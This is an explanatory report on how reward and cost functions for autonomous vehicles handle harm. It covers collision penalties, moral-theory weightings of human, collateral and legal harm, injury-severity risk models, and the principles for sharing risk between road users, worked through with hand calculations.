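# Harm Dimensions in Reward Functions for Autonomous Vehicles

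## What a reward function is and what it usually contains

An autonomous vehicle drives itself for all or part of a journey, using sensors to detect its surroundings and software to choose its speed and steering. Engineers build some of that software by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. After each step of driving, the program receives a number from a formula called the reward function, and over many repetitions it shifts towards the behaviour that produces the highest total.

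Most published reward functions reward the car for making progress along the road and penalize it for crashing. A smaller body of research is about whether to split the crash penalty into separate scores for different kinds of harm, called harm dimensions. Three of these recur in the literature. Human harm is death or injury to people. Collateral harm is harm that the vehicle's response to a danger causes to people, animals or property that were not originally in danger. Legal harm is a looser label that covers harm to a person who was acting lawfully, breaches of traffic law by the vehicle, and liability.

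### A car approaching a parked van

Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second towards a van parked in its lane, a little over 30 metres ahead. The state describes the situation at one moment, including the car's position, speed and heading, the van's position and the oncoming traffic. An action is something the car can do next, such as braking, holding its speed or steering out. The policy maps each state to a probability for each available action. The action leads to a new state, which depends partly on chance, since somebody may step out from behind the van. The reward function then assigns a number to the step. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write it as R(s, a, s′) because it can depend on the state, the action and the resulting state.

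A single step matters less than the whole drive. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return across random outcomes. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) points out that a low discount factor γ makes the learner short-sighted.

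Changing the discount factor γ can change whether the learner avoids a collision, even when the collision penalty stays the same. In an invented example, each step lasts one second, every 10 metres of progress earns 1 point, and a collision loses 50 points. A car that holds its lane and speed earns 1 point in each of three steps and hits the van in the fourth. A car that slows to 5 metres per second and steers round the van earns half a point in each of eight steps. With γ = 0.9, the crash is worth about −33.7 points and the careful pass about 2.8, so the learner slows down. With γ = 0.2, the penalty, three steps away, shrinks to 0.4 of a point. Driving into the van then scores 0.84 and going round it 0.63, so the learner drives into the van.

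Real states contain more than this one, though often not much more. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers work in CARLA, an open driving simulator. Policies there that take only numbers as input receive anywhere from four to six values (position, heading, speed) to twenty or more when neighbouring vehicles and lane offsets are included. Other designs use an overhead image of the scene, some with a separate layer for pedestrians. Actions range from a handful of commands to continuous steering and throttle. A simulator records what the car has hit, so the penalty can depend on it, but a policy whose input shows only "obstacle ahead" has little basis for treating a child and a bollard differently.

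### Cars that plan and do not learn

Many driving systems plan by generating candidate paths, scoring each with a cost function and choosing the one with the lowest cost. Knox and colleagues compare the terms used in neighbouring fields, and list the equivalent of reward in motion planning and control theory as "−1 × cost". Designing a cost function for a planner is therefore the same problem as designing a reward function for a learner, with the sign reversed. If the cost function adds 50 for any collision, it doesn't distinguish between victims, and neither does the equivalent reward function. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, likewise hold that the limits they find in driving rewards also apply to the objective functions of modular, non-learning systems.

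### The four usual groups of terms

Abouelazm and colleagues sorted the terms in published driving rewards into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules. They set aside terms that only help the program learn or explore. Because they reviewed research papers, their work is good evidence of the rewards researchers describe but weak evidence of what any manufacturer uses on public roads.

Progress terms reward distance covered, speed, keeping near a target speed or reaching the destination. Comfort terms penalise hard acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and abrupt steering; nine of the reviewed papers have no comfort term. Traffic-rule terms are mostly elementary. They cover staying in the lane, keeping to the speed limit and, in a few scenarios, giving way. No paper in the review enforces the speed limit strictly. The penalty grows with the excess, so speeding can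 still be worthwhile if it earns enough reward elsewhere.

Safety terms either estimate risk before a collision happens or penalize the collision itself. The risk estimates use the distance to other vehicles or the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present course and speed. The simplest collision penalty, which Abouelazm and colleagues find in about a dozen papers, is a fixed value in any step where the car hits something and zero in every other step.

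The penalty x is a negative number that the designer picks by hand. It does not depend on who or what the car struck, or how hard. The reviewers object to it because a scrape at walking pace gets the same penalty as running down a pedestrian at speed.

If the car steers round the van without slowing, its return over eight seconds with γ = 0.9 rises from 2.8 to 5.7. Suppose that a pedestrian may step out from behind the van in the fourth second, and that only the slower car could stop in time. With the invented numbers above, passing at full speed still has the higher expected return until the chance of hitting the pedestrian exceeds about 7 per cent. No designer would defend that threshold, and probably none would notice that their choice of numbers had set it. A larger x lowers the threshold, but it makes the car equally cautious around traffic cones.

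Some of the reviewed papers vary the penalty. Two base it on the kind of road user involved, two base it on the damage that the simulator reports, and one increases it with the square of the car's speed. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend that designers consider both severity and the type of road user, but warn that both are hard to establish outside a simulator and that damage is extremely hard to calculate there.

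### How designers combine the terms

The learner needs one number, so the groups have to be merged. Abouelazm and colleagues cite thirteen papers that add the terms as they stand and nine that first multiply each by a hand-tuned weight:

$$r = w_{safety} r_{safety} + w_{progress} r_{progress} + w_{comfort} r_{comfort} + w_{rules} r_{rules}$$

According to Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, current models still typically use a weighted linear combination of task completion, safety, efficiency, comfort and compliance with traffic law. The mix depends on the task. A parking system earns most of its reward for its final position and heading, while a racing system earns most of its reward for lap time. In their account, safety means penalties for collisions or leaving the road, together with risk measures such as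 time to collision. They leave ethics to other surveys. They also report alternatives to the plain sum, including a design that mainly rewards completing the route and handles infractions by ending the drive or applying a multiplier that lowers the score. Reward formulas written by a language model still collapse several terms into a single number, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) notes.

Two recent reward functions score how safely and efficiently a car drives, but neither has a term for the victim of a crash. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards the car for distance along the lane and for speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, and penalises it for drifting from the lane centre. At the end of the drive, the car receives a bonus for finishing, a fixed penalty for leaving the road, or a fixed penalty for a crash, whatever it hit. In *Autonomous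 Vehicle Decision-Making Framework for Considering Malicious Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections*, Li, Hua and Sun (2024) give safety, efficiency and comfort weights that add up to 1, and vary the safety weight with time to collision. They count obedience to traffic rules as part of safety, but the safety term depends only on the car's speed, its distance from the middle of the junction and time to collision. Traffic law enters that term as a speed limit, which sets a reference value.

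A newer route to a reward starts from a benchmark, a standard test on which research groups compare their systems. Many driving models now learn first by imitating human drivers and go through a second stage of refinement afterwards. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, report that a common choice of reward for this second stage is the benchmark score itself, such as the one from NAVSIM, which tests planned paths against recorded traffic. *ReactDrive* (2026), which uses the score for evaluation, gives the formula:

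$$PDMS = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

TTC stands for time to collision, EP for progress and C for comfort. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it does not. NC concerns collisions and multiplies everything else, so if it is zero, the score for the whole scene is zero. This treats crashes more strictly than a sum would, because no amount of progress can make up for a zero.

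The collision term, NC, is still coarse. As *iPad* (2025) describes it, NC drops to 0 when the car's outline overlaps a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle, and to 0.5 when it overlaps a static object. Hitting a cyclist therefore scores the same as hitting a lorry. NC also counts only collisions for which the car is at fault, which *FlowR2A* (2026) defines as front collisions, collisions with stopped objects, and side collisions while the car straddles lanes or is off the drivable area. An injury outside those cases does not change the score. The comfort term is more detailed, with a limit of 4.89 metres per second squared on sideways acceleration and separate limits for speeding up, braking and two kinds of jerk.

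### What makes something a harm dimension

Knox and colleagues call driving a multiattribute problem. They list attributes that might count, including progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, the passengers' experience, wear on the vehicle, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars and the climate. Only some of these are harms. In this report, a harm dimension is a separate score that counts a loss to somebody or something and enters into the number that the vehicle's software maximises.

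Progress fails the first condition because distance driven is a benefit, and a car that stands still forgoes it without injuring anyone. Time to collision is grouped with the safety terms, but it also fails because it predicts harm rather than measuring it. A near miss with a pram and a near miss with a skip can have the same time to collision. Comfort is a borderline case, since hard braking can hurt a passenger but the usual thresholds track unpleasantness. Rule breaches fit worst. A car that crosses a solid line on an empty road breaks the law but harms nobody, and calling the breach a legal harm stretches the meaning of "harm".

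The second condition separates harm dimensions from safety metrics used only for evaluation. A count of injuries per million kilometres may be an excellent measure of harm and still have no effect on the policy if it is compiled after training ends. The distinction depends on how a metric is used. The NAVSIM score evaluates a finished system in *ReactDrive*, but in the work that Yang and colleagues survey, it shapes the system during training.

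Suppose a pedestrian steps out on the street with the van, and the car swerves into the opposite lane and injures a cyclist riding there lawfully. A single collision term records −50. Separate dimensions record the same injury as human harm, as collateral harm (the cyclist was in no danger until the car swerved) and as legal harm, which is recorded twice if the car also crossed a solid line. This lets the designer see what kind of event it was, but the designer can also count the same injury three times by mistake.

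One intermediate design, in *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), keeps the standard driving objectives and adds an "ethical risk cost" that combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm. Another, in *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues, 2025), goes further and distinguishes collateral, legal and human harm within a scheme that classifies harms by what the vehicle did and who was hurt.

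### Three moral theories and credence

Designers who use separate scores must still decide how much each should count, and some turn to moral philosophy for an answer. They write a scoring rule for each moral theory. Pradhan and colleagues describe each of their rules as analogous to a standard reward function.

Utilitarianism judges an act by its consequences for the welfare of everyone affected, counting each person equally. Driving researchers usually reduce this to adding up harm. The version in Pradhan and colleagues does not distinguish between kinds of harm or death, so a swerve that kills one person and spares two is always better than staying in lane.

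Deontology judges an act by duties and prohibitions, some of which hold even when breaking them would lead to a better overall outcome. Pradhan and colleagues reduce it to a rule that counts harm the vehicle causes by acting but not harm that results from its inaction. Under this rule, the swerve counts as one death and staying in lane as none. Many deontologists would find this too crude, since a car's owner or maker may well have a duty to prevent harm.

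Justice concerns what people are owed. Pradhan and colleagues base it on impartiality, which means treating like cases alike and ignoring irrelevant details, and desert, which means giving people their due for what they have done. They disregard age, gender and social status but consider whether someone is crossing the road lawfully.

Credence is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a designer places in a moral theory. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) argues that because people still disagree widely about morality, a machine should take that uncertainty into account when it acts. A designer might hold a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. These figures express confidence in the theories and are not weights on harms. They don't determine how many points to deduct for a death on the utilitarian scale, or how those points compare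 with points on the deontological scale.

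## Splitting harm into actions and attributes

Pradhan and colleagues choose how many points to deduct for a death or a swerve under utilitarianism, deontology and justice, and they use few enough numbers to check by hand. They reuse the code of Ecoffet and Lehman, who covered utilitarianism and deontology, and add justice. An earlier four-page paper from the same group, *Advancing Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, dealt with lawful and unlawful actors, and the longer paper adds an animal.

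### A trolley on a grid

The simulation uses a trolley instead of a car. The trolley moves one square at a time towards X people on the track. The software controls a figure, called the agent, that can step up, down, left or right. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits whoever is there. Otherwise it hits the X people ahead.

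In driving terms, flipping the switch means swerving, and doing nothing means staying in lane. Nobody can brake and every outcome is certain, so the scheme leaves out the probability of a collision and the severity of an injury, which Li and Okhrin combine in their ethical risk cost.

Ecoffet and Lehman also built versions with other options. In one, the agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley. In another, it must first lie to a guard who protects him. A third has a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people. They included it to test whether an option that neither theory ever favours can change the choice between the others.

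Pradhan and colleagues draw on these events for their list of harms and add entries for who gets hurt:

| Harm | When it occurs |
|---|---|
| Collateral | The agent switches the trolley to the side track, where it kills people |
| Legal act | The agent's action harms someone who is acting lawfully |
| Pushed | The agent pushes the large man onto the track |
| Uncaused | The agent does nothing and the trolley hits the X people ahead |
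| Lies | The agent lies to the guard |
| Human | The agent's action harms a human |
| Doomsday | The agent takes the worst action available |

A harm is an action harm if it follows from what the agent does, and a dimensional harm if it depends on an attribute of the victim. The attributes come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare.

### What each theory deducts

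The weights differ by theory. A dash means that the theory has no entry for that harm.

| Harm | Type | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm, of whatever kind | action | – | −1 | – |
| Pushed | action | −4 | – | −2 |
| Collateral | action | −1 | – | −1 |
| Lies | action | −0.5 | – | −0.5 |
| Legal act | dimensional | – | – | −1 |
| Human | dimensional | – | – | −1 |
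| Doomsday | action | −100 | −300 | −100 |

Uncaused harm has no separate weight. Under utilitarianism, the general weight of −1 applies to it. Under deontology, it carries no penalty, which is consistent with a rule that disregards the results of inaction. Under justice, the people ahead count only through their attributes of being human and acting lawfully.

Pradhan and colleagues give brief reasons for the justice column. They deduct one point each for collateral harm and harm to lawful people because everyone in the scene has a right to life. They deduct another for harm to humans because humans can reason and take part in society. Pushing the large man loses two points because it uses him to protect others, and lying loses half a point because it goes against the norms of a rational society.

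Pushing, lying and doomsday have no obvious equivalent on a road. *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Thapa, Griffith and Rathore) uses the same underlying model and leaves out pushing as improbable and unrealistic. That leaves collateral, legal and human harm as the parts of the justice column a car could use.

### The reward equation

Pradhan and colleagues combine the weights in one equation:

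$$R(s, a, s') = \sum_{i} C_i \left[ W_i(s, a, s') + \sum_{0}^{n} D_n \right]$$

As before, R is the reward for one step, with state s, action a and resulting state s′. C<sub>i</sub> is the credence in moral theory i, and the credences add up to 1. W<sub>i</sub> is theory i's score for the step, which Ecoffet and Lehman call its choice-worthiness, and here it contains the action harms. D is the list of dimensional charges, such as −1 for a human and −1 for a lawful person, and the inner sum adds up those that apply.

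Without the inner sum, this is the credence-weighted reward that Ecoffet and Lehman consider first and find inadequate. Multiplying every deontological score by ten doesn't change how deontology ranks the actions, but it makes deontology contribute ten times as much to the total. In their simulations, Pradhan and colleagues therefore follow Ecoffet and Lehman and choose the action by a vote among the theories.

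The equation also has a gap. D carries no index for the theory, although in the table of weights only justice has dimensional charges. Take an animal on the side track, one lawful person ahead and a credence of one third in each theory. If the dimensional charges belong to justice alone, the scores are:

| Theory | Divert and hit the animal | Stay and hit the person |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
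| Utilitarianism | −1 | −1 |
| Justice | −1 | −2 |
| Credence-weighted total | −1 | −1 |

The result is a tie between an animal and a person. Read literally, the equation also adds the two points for a lawful human to the deontological and utilitarian brackets. The penalty for staying is then 2.33 points, the penalty for diverting is still 1, and the agent diverts. Because the credences add up to 1, the literal version applies the dimensional penalties in full even when the designer has no credence in justice. The sensible fix is to write D<sub>i,n</sub>, with zeros for theories that ignore attributes. This fits the table of weights but brings back the tie.

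### Scoring the scenarios by hand

The justice column is easiest to test alone, with the credence in justice set to 1. The sums below count each charge once per victim.

In the first of the two new scenarios, a man is crossing the side track unlawfully while X people cross lawfully ahead. Pradhan and colleagues make him young, fit and of high social status, but these attributes have no weight under justice. Diverting scores −2, losing one point for collateral harm and one for harming a human. Staying scores −2X, losing two points for each person ahead, one for being human and one for acting lawfully. The options tie when there is one person ahead, and diverting scores better when there are two or more.

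The other scenario puts an animal on the side track. Diverting scores −1, for collateral harm only, and staying scores −2X, as before, so diverting scores better even when only one person is ahead. This assumes that collateral harm includes animals. The listed definition mentions only people, but Pradhan and colleagues title the scenario "Animal Collateral Harm".

They do not test a variant with one lawful bystander on the side track. Diverting would then incur all three penalties, for a total of −3, while staying would score −2X, where X is the number of people ahead. The agent should therefore stay if one person is ahead (−2 against −3) and divert if two are (−3 against −4).

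The same arithmetic gives a price for every kind of victim in either position:

| Victim | On the side track | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful person | −3 | −2 |
| Unlawful crosser | −2 | −1 |
| Animal | −1 | 0 |

Hitting an unlawful crosser on the side track carries the same penalty as hitting a lawful person ahead, because the extra point for diverting cancels the extra point for obeying the law. That balance may be defensible, but it is harder to defend giving an unlawful crosser ahead the same penalty as an animal on the side track. If a jaywalker is ahead and a dog is on the side track, the agent has no reason to prefer hitting the dog. If there are two dogs on the side track, the reward function favors running over the jaywalker.

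Setting the penalty for harming a human to 10 points removes this result, because the penalty is then 10 for the jaywalker ahead and 1 for each dog. In the first scenario, the options still tie with one person, and the car still swerves with two. The equal weights therefore caused the problem, and the designer can change them without giving up separate penalties.

The large man case exposes a different weakness. If he is standing there lawfully, pushing him scores −4, made up of −2 for the push, −1 because he is human and −1 because he is acting lawfully. Staying scores −2X for X people ahead, so pushing scores better when X is three or more. Pradhan and colleagues justify the push penalty by saying that justice treats the man as an end in himself. That sounds like a prohibition, but the reward function only adds the penalty to the other terms, so the harm to three people is enough to outweigh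 it.

### Per person or per event

Pradhan and colleagues do not specify whether each penalty applies once per victim or once per event. If each applies once per event, the two options in the first scenario tie for every value of X. Diverting scores −2, and staying also scores −2 (−1 for harming humans and −1 for harming lawful people), however many people the trolley hits. With a lawful bystander on the side track, the agent should always stay, because staying scores −2 and diverting scores −3.

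The history of the numbers somewhat supports this reading. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two people on the side track instead of one, the utilitarian score falls from −1 to −2, but the deontological score stays at −1. Thapa and colleagues use the same figures. The justice weight for collateral harm matches the deontological one, so it may work the same way.

The reasons given for the justice weights favour counting charges per person. If the charges protect a right to life, each person ahead has that right, and killing five people violates it five times. A hybrid could apply one collateral charge per swerve and attribute charges per person. The three hand-scored cases don't distinguish this hybrid from a full per-person count, because each has only one victim on the side track. A case with two unlawful crossers on the side track and two lawful people ahead would distinguish them. Swerving and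 staying on course would both score −4 under the full per-person count, but under the hybrid swerving would score −3 and staying on course −4.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) defines penalties for both ways of counting harm, using a driving agent that can stay on course or swerve left or right. The utilitarian penalty is proportional to the number of people injured. The Kantian penalty is a flat −100 if the agent swerves and injures anyone, and zero otherwise. Under the Kantian rule, swerving into five people therefore carries the same penalty as swerving into one, and staying on course carries none, however many people are ahead.

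These formulas show how designers write such rules, but not how well the rules work. Mbrice and colleagues leave both formulas switched off by default and rely mainly on a reward learned from human judgements. Only two people supplied those judgements in their study of 200 scenarios. They describe the Kantian formula as a penalty for using a pedestrian as a means, but it applies to any swerve that injures somebody, even if the injury is an unwanted side effect. The Pradhan scheme distinguishes the two cases, with separate entries for pushing and collateral harm.

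### Where the split gives way

Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, hold that an ethical framework for these vehicles needs clearly defined moral attributes. The Pradhan scheme does not meet this requirement, because Pradhan and colleagues list legal and human harm as action harms but mark both as dimensional in their table of weights.

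The label affects the result because the listed definitions count legal and human harm only when the agent's action inflicts it. Under a literal reading, doing nothing causes neither. Justice gives no weight to harm the agent doesn't cause, so staying on course would carry no penalty however many people were ahead, while any swerve that hit somebody would carry a penalty. Justice would then recommend the same choice as deontology in every case.

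Pradhan and colleagues report the opposite, that once the agent has information about legal status, its choice in the unlawful-crosser scenario contradicts deontology. The program presumably follows the table of weights, and legal and human harm count whether or not the agent acts. Anyone rebuilding the scheme from the definitions alone could easily get this wrong.

A deeper difficulty is that action harms and dimensional harms overlap. Action harms describe what the vehicle did and dimensional harms describe who was hurt, so every death counts as both. The −3 for the lawful bystander therefore penalizes one death three times, and the injured cyclist in the van example involves the same overlap.

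### Double counting and deliberate extra weight

Knox and colleagues call such overlaps redundant attributes. In their driving example, a designer penalises both collisions and the cost of repairing the car. Both penalties include the damage that a collision does to the car, but only the collision penalty discourages harm to people and other objects, and only the repair penalty discourages a driving style that wears the car out.

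Suppose a scrape does 2 points of damage to the car and 1 point to a fence. If the collision penalty is −3 and the repair penalty is −2, the car loses 5 points for 3 points of damage, because both penalties count the damage to the car. This makes the car too careful about its own bodywork compared with everything else, and the designer may not notice because each penalty looks reasonable on its own.

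As a remedy, Knox and colleagues propose dividing the collision penalty into harm to humans and animals, harm to external objects, and added repair costs. The designer then deletes the repair part, because the general repair penalty already covers it. In the invented example, the total falls to −3.

That remedy does not carry over directly to the lawful bystander, because a designer can separate repair costs from the rest of a collision but cannot divide a death into a human part and a lawful part. The designer can instead set a single penalty for each kind of victim in each position, as in the table of six penalties above. The penalty for a lawful bystander may still be −3, but the designer now has to defend it as one number.

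Setting the six penalties directly also gives designers more freedom. In the Pradhan scheme, three weights determine all six, so diverting onto a person adds exactly as much to the penalty as diverting onto an animal. A designer who thinks that steering into a bystander is a grave wrong but steering into a fox is merely regrettable cannot express that difference with a single collateral weight.

Knox and colleagues treat redundancy as a warning to look closer, whereas some of their other checks identify a definite problem. In the repair example, nobody meant to penalize the same dent twice, and removing one of the penalties leaves no damage uncounted. In the bystander's case, a designer might have separate reasons for all three penalties: a person died, the vehicle endangered someone who had been safe, and that person had kept to the rules. The extra weight is then deliberate, although people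 may still dispute whether lawful conduct should earn protection.

Each charge needs a reason that the other charges do not already use, and the designer should be willing to accept the total as a single figure. Pradhan and colleagues base the collateral charge in the justice column on the right to life, but the people ahead have the same right, so that right cannot explain why hitting someone after a swerve should carry a larger charge. The usual explanation is the deontological idea that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

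If that is the real reason, the scheme also double-counts across theories, because a designer who divides credence equally between deontology and justice penalizes the swerve under both. With a lawful bystander on the side track, diverting loses 2 points and staying loses X, so diverting scores better only if at least three people are ahead. Without the collateral penalty in the justice column, diverting would lose 1.5 points and two people would be enough. The designer may have given credence to justice out of concern for desert and equal treatment, but part of that credence strengthens the rule against swerving.

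### What separate scores provide

Pradhan and colleagues present their reward structure as a way to make the agent's reasons transparent. In the example of the unlawful crosser with two lawful people ahead, the totals are −2 for diverting and −4 for staying. The separate scores show that two of the four penalty points for staying came from the lawful status of the people ahead. Without that penalty, both options would score −2, so an investigator can tell that legal status decided the case. The investigator can also confirm that age, gender and social status had no weight under justice.

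This records why diverting scored better. It explains the software less completely, because a trained policy can choose an action that scores badly, and the scores show what training rewarded but not how the policy reached a particular choice.

The scores do not justify the weights either. The record shows that acting lawfully counted for as much as being human, but it contains no argument that it should. Thapa and colleagues use responses from the Moral Machine to set the credences but hard-code the points that each theory deducts. Two members of the group, Rathore and Griffith, claim a similar method in their patent application, *Integrating Human and AI Preferences in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The method derives credences from human judgements and assigns numerical severity weights to actions under utilitarian and deontological theories. The application's 20 claims include no procedure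 for choosing those weights and do not mention justice or dimensional harm.

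## Human harm: measuring injury and sharing risk between people

The Pradhan scheme deducts one point for harming a human, and every hit on its grid is certain. Harm is seldom certain in traffic. A car passing a parked van usually chooses between paths that each carry a small chance of injuring someone, slightly or seriously. To compare the paths, a designer needs a number for each person's risk on each path and a rule for combining those numbers across people.

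Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, provide both a measure of injury and a way to share risk between people. Their planner does not learn. It follows the lowest-cost candidate path for one time step, then scores a new set of candidates. But Li and Okhrin adopt the same formulation of risk for the ethical cost in their reinforcement learning agent.

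### Risk as probability times severity

For each person near a path, Geisslinger and colleagues define risk as expected harm:

$$R = p \times H$$

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is its severity, on a scale from 0 (no harm to humans) to 1 (the greatest possible harm).

The planner estimates p, the probability of a collision, using a neural network that predicts where each road user is heading. The prediction is a bell-shaped distribution around the most likely route, and the planner uses it to calculate p at each of the car's planned positions. Adding up p × H, the probability times the harm, across these positions could count a collision with the same pedestrian many times, so the planner keeps only the highest value along the path.

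The severity H takes two steps. The first is the change in speed that the collision forces on a road user, because a sudden change of speed is what injures people. For a road user of mass m and speed v, struck by another of mass M and speed w, it is

$$\Delta v = \frac{M}{m + M}\,u, \qquad u^2 = v^2 + w^2 - 2vw\cos\alpha$$

where α is the angle between the two directions of travel and u is the speed at which the two road users approach each other. The fraction divides that speed according to mass, and the lighter party takes the larger share.

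The second step turns the speed change into a severity with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{area}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues used crash records from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, to fit the coefficients, with one curve for protected road users, such as people in cars and lorries, and another for unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The term c<sub>area</sub> adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. They made the impact areas symmetrical to reduce a bias in the records against front-seat passengers.

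The curve gives the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, which means at least one injury of grade 3 or higher on a standard medical scale that runs up to 6. R is therefore roughly the chance that this path ends with this person seriously injured. The model leaves out property damage, age, gender and quality of life.

Geisslinger and colleagues decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury, so they count every injury of grade 3 or higher the same. Two collisions with equal chances of such an injury get equal scores, even if one is much more likely to kill.

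### A pedestrian at two speeds

Suppose a 75 kg pedestrian steps out from behind the van at 1.5 metres per second, at right angles to the path of a 1,500 kg car. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, their relative speed is about 10.1 metres per second. The collision changes the pedestrian's velocity by 1,500/1,575 of that, or 9.6 metres per second, and the car occupants' velocity by about 0.5 metres per second. If the car is travelling at 5 metres per second, the pedestrian's change in velocity falls to 5.0 metres per second.

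This illustration uses assumed coefficients of c<sub>0</sub> = 5, c<sub>1</sub> = 0.4 and c<sub>area</sub> = 0. They give about a 10 per cent chance of serious injury at a speed change of 6.94 metres per second, the point at which *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) begins to class a pedestrian's injury as severe. H is 0.24 at the higher speed and 0.05 at the lower one, so halving the speed cuts the severity to about a fifth.

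Slowing down usually also makes a collision less likely. If the collision probability p is 5 per cent at 10 metres per second and 2 per cent at 5 metres per second, slowing from the higher speed to the lower one cuts the risk from 0.012 to 0.0009, about a thirteenth of its original value.

Real injury data don't always rise so steeply with impact speed. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) reproduces figures from 108 British collisions between vehicles and pedestrians. At 10 to 20 km/h, the range that includes the slower car, 40 per cent of the injuries were severe and none were fatal. At 30 to 40 km/h, the range that includes the faster one, the severe share was barely higher, at 43 per cent, and 4 per cent were fatal. These figures show that the benefit of slowing down depends heavily on which injuries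 the designer counts. They do not refute a steep curve, because the sample is small and the British categories differ from MAIS3+.

### A scale that climbs faster

Pickering and Burnham use a different severity model for a car that must hit either a rigid barrier or a group of pedestrians. For the pedestrians, they measure impact speed. For the car's occupants, they measure how far the front of the car crumples, using a model of a 2010 Toyota Yaris whose crumple zone is 0.59 metres long. They place both measures on the same five severity levels, and a value between two levels belongs partly to each. They assign the levels 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400 penalty points per person.

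The two models diverge at high speed. As impact speed increases from 20 to 24.6 metres per second, the illustrative logistic curve rises only from 0.93 to 0.99, because serious injury is already almost certain, while the five-level cost rises from about 560 to 14,400. Pickering and Burnham chose the steep scale to steer the car away from severe collisions and did not fit it to injury data. Their numbers therefore combine an estimate of how badly people will be hurt with a judgement about how much worse a severe injury is than a moderate one.

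Small errors matter on such a scale. In the main example, a car with two occupants is travelling at 20 metres per second, brakes 10 metres before the obstacle and hits it at 17.3 metres per second. Hitting one pedestrian would count for 238 points, so hitting two would count for 476. Hitting the barrier would crumple the car by 0.687 metres, which belongs 71 per cent to the 576-point level and 29 per cent to the 36-point level, giving 417 points per occupant and 834 for both.

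Pickering and Burnham instead report 390, which results from swapping the two percentages. They conclude that the car hits the barrier, which follows from 390, but with 834 it would steer into the two pedestrians, and would do so even if there were three. Their barrier figures for initial speeds of 12 and 16 metres per second follow the formula, so the error affects only the fastest case.

### Not knowing how bad the injury will be

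One objection to all these models is that the car must choose before the severity of the harm is known. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this problem, since the software lacks information about how occupants are sitting or how strong a particular vehicle is, and its perception is uncertain. The crash records behind injury curves come from a few countries, and researchers often had to estimate the impact speeds. Tolksdorf (2026) adds that uncertainty about whether a pedestrian is present can lead a vehicle to intervene wrongly.

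Risk is an average, so part of the answer is for the car to average the severity over the plausible speed changes instead of reading the curve only at its best guess. Suppose the best guess for the pedestrian's speed change is 9.6 metres per second, but the true value is equally likely to be 6.6 or 12.6. The severities at those two values are 0.09 and 0.51, which average 0.30, while the severity at the best guess is 0.24. The curve bends upwards in this range, so a car that ignores its uncertainty will underestimate the harm.

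Averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction. If the records contain few children, the curve may understate the danger to every child the car meets. Geisslinger and colleagues include only one source of uncertainty, the prediction of where others will go, and warn that any bias in the risk model directly biases the decisions.

### Lowest total, equal shares or the worst-off

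The planner has to combine the risks that each path poses to each person. Geisslinger and colleagues do this with three principles and a fourth term that reduces the protection of people responsible for the danger.

The Bayes principle minimises total risk. For n road users it takes the average:

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} R_i$$

The equality principle minimises the average gap in risk between pairs of people:

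$$J_E = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The maximin principle, which they trace to the philosopher John Rawls, protects whoever would be worst off. It looks for the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path and disregards how likely it is:

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ is at least 1 and shrinks this term, which would otherwise be far larger than the other two. It is not the discount factor in a learner's return.

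In the following invented case, a car can steer out past the van, hold its lane or brake hard with a lorry close behind. Each cell shows the collision probability, the severity and the resulting risk.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer out | 1% × 0.1 = 0.001 | 2% × 0.5 = 0.010 | 1% × 0.1 = 0.001 |
| Hold the lane | 5% × 0.1 = 0.005 | 1% × 0.6 = 0.006 | 1% × 0.5 = 0.005 |
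| Brake hard | 10% × 0.1 = 0.010 | 2% × 0.2 = 0.004 | 2% × 0.2 = 0.004 |

The three principles each prefer a different path:

| Path | Average risk | Average gap | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer out | **0.0040** | 0.0060 | 0.5 |
| Hold the lane | 0.0053 | **0.0007** | 0.6 |
| Brake hard | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | **0.2** |

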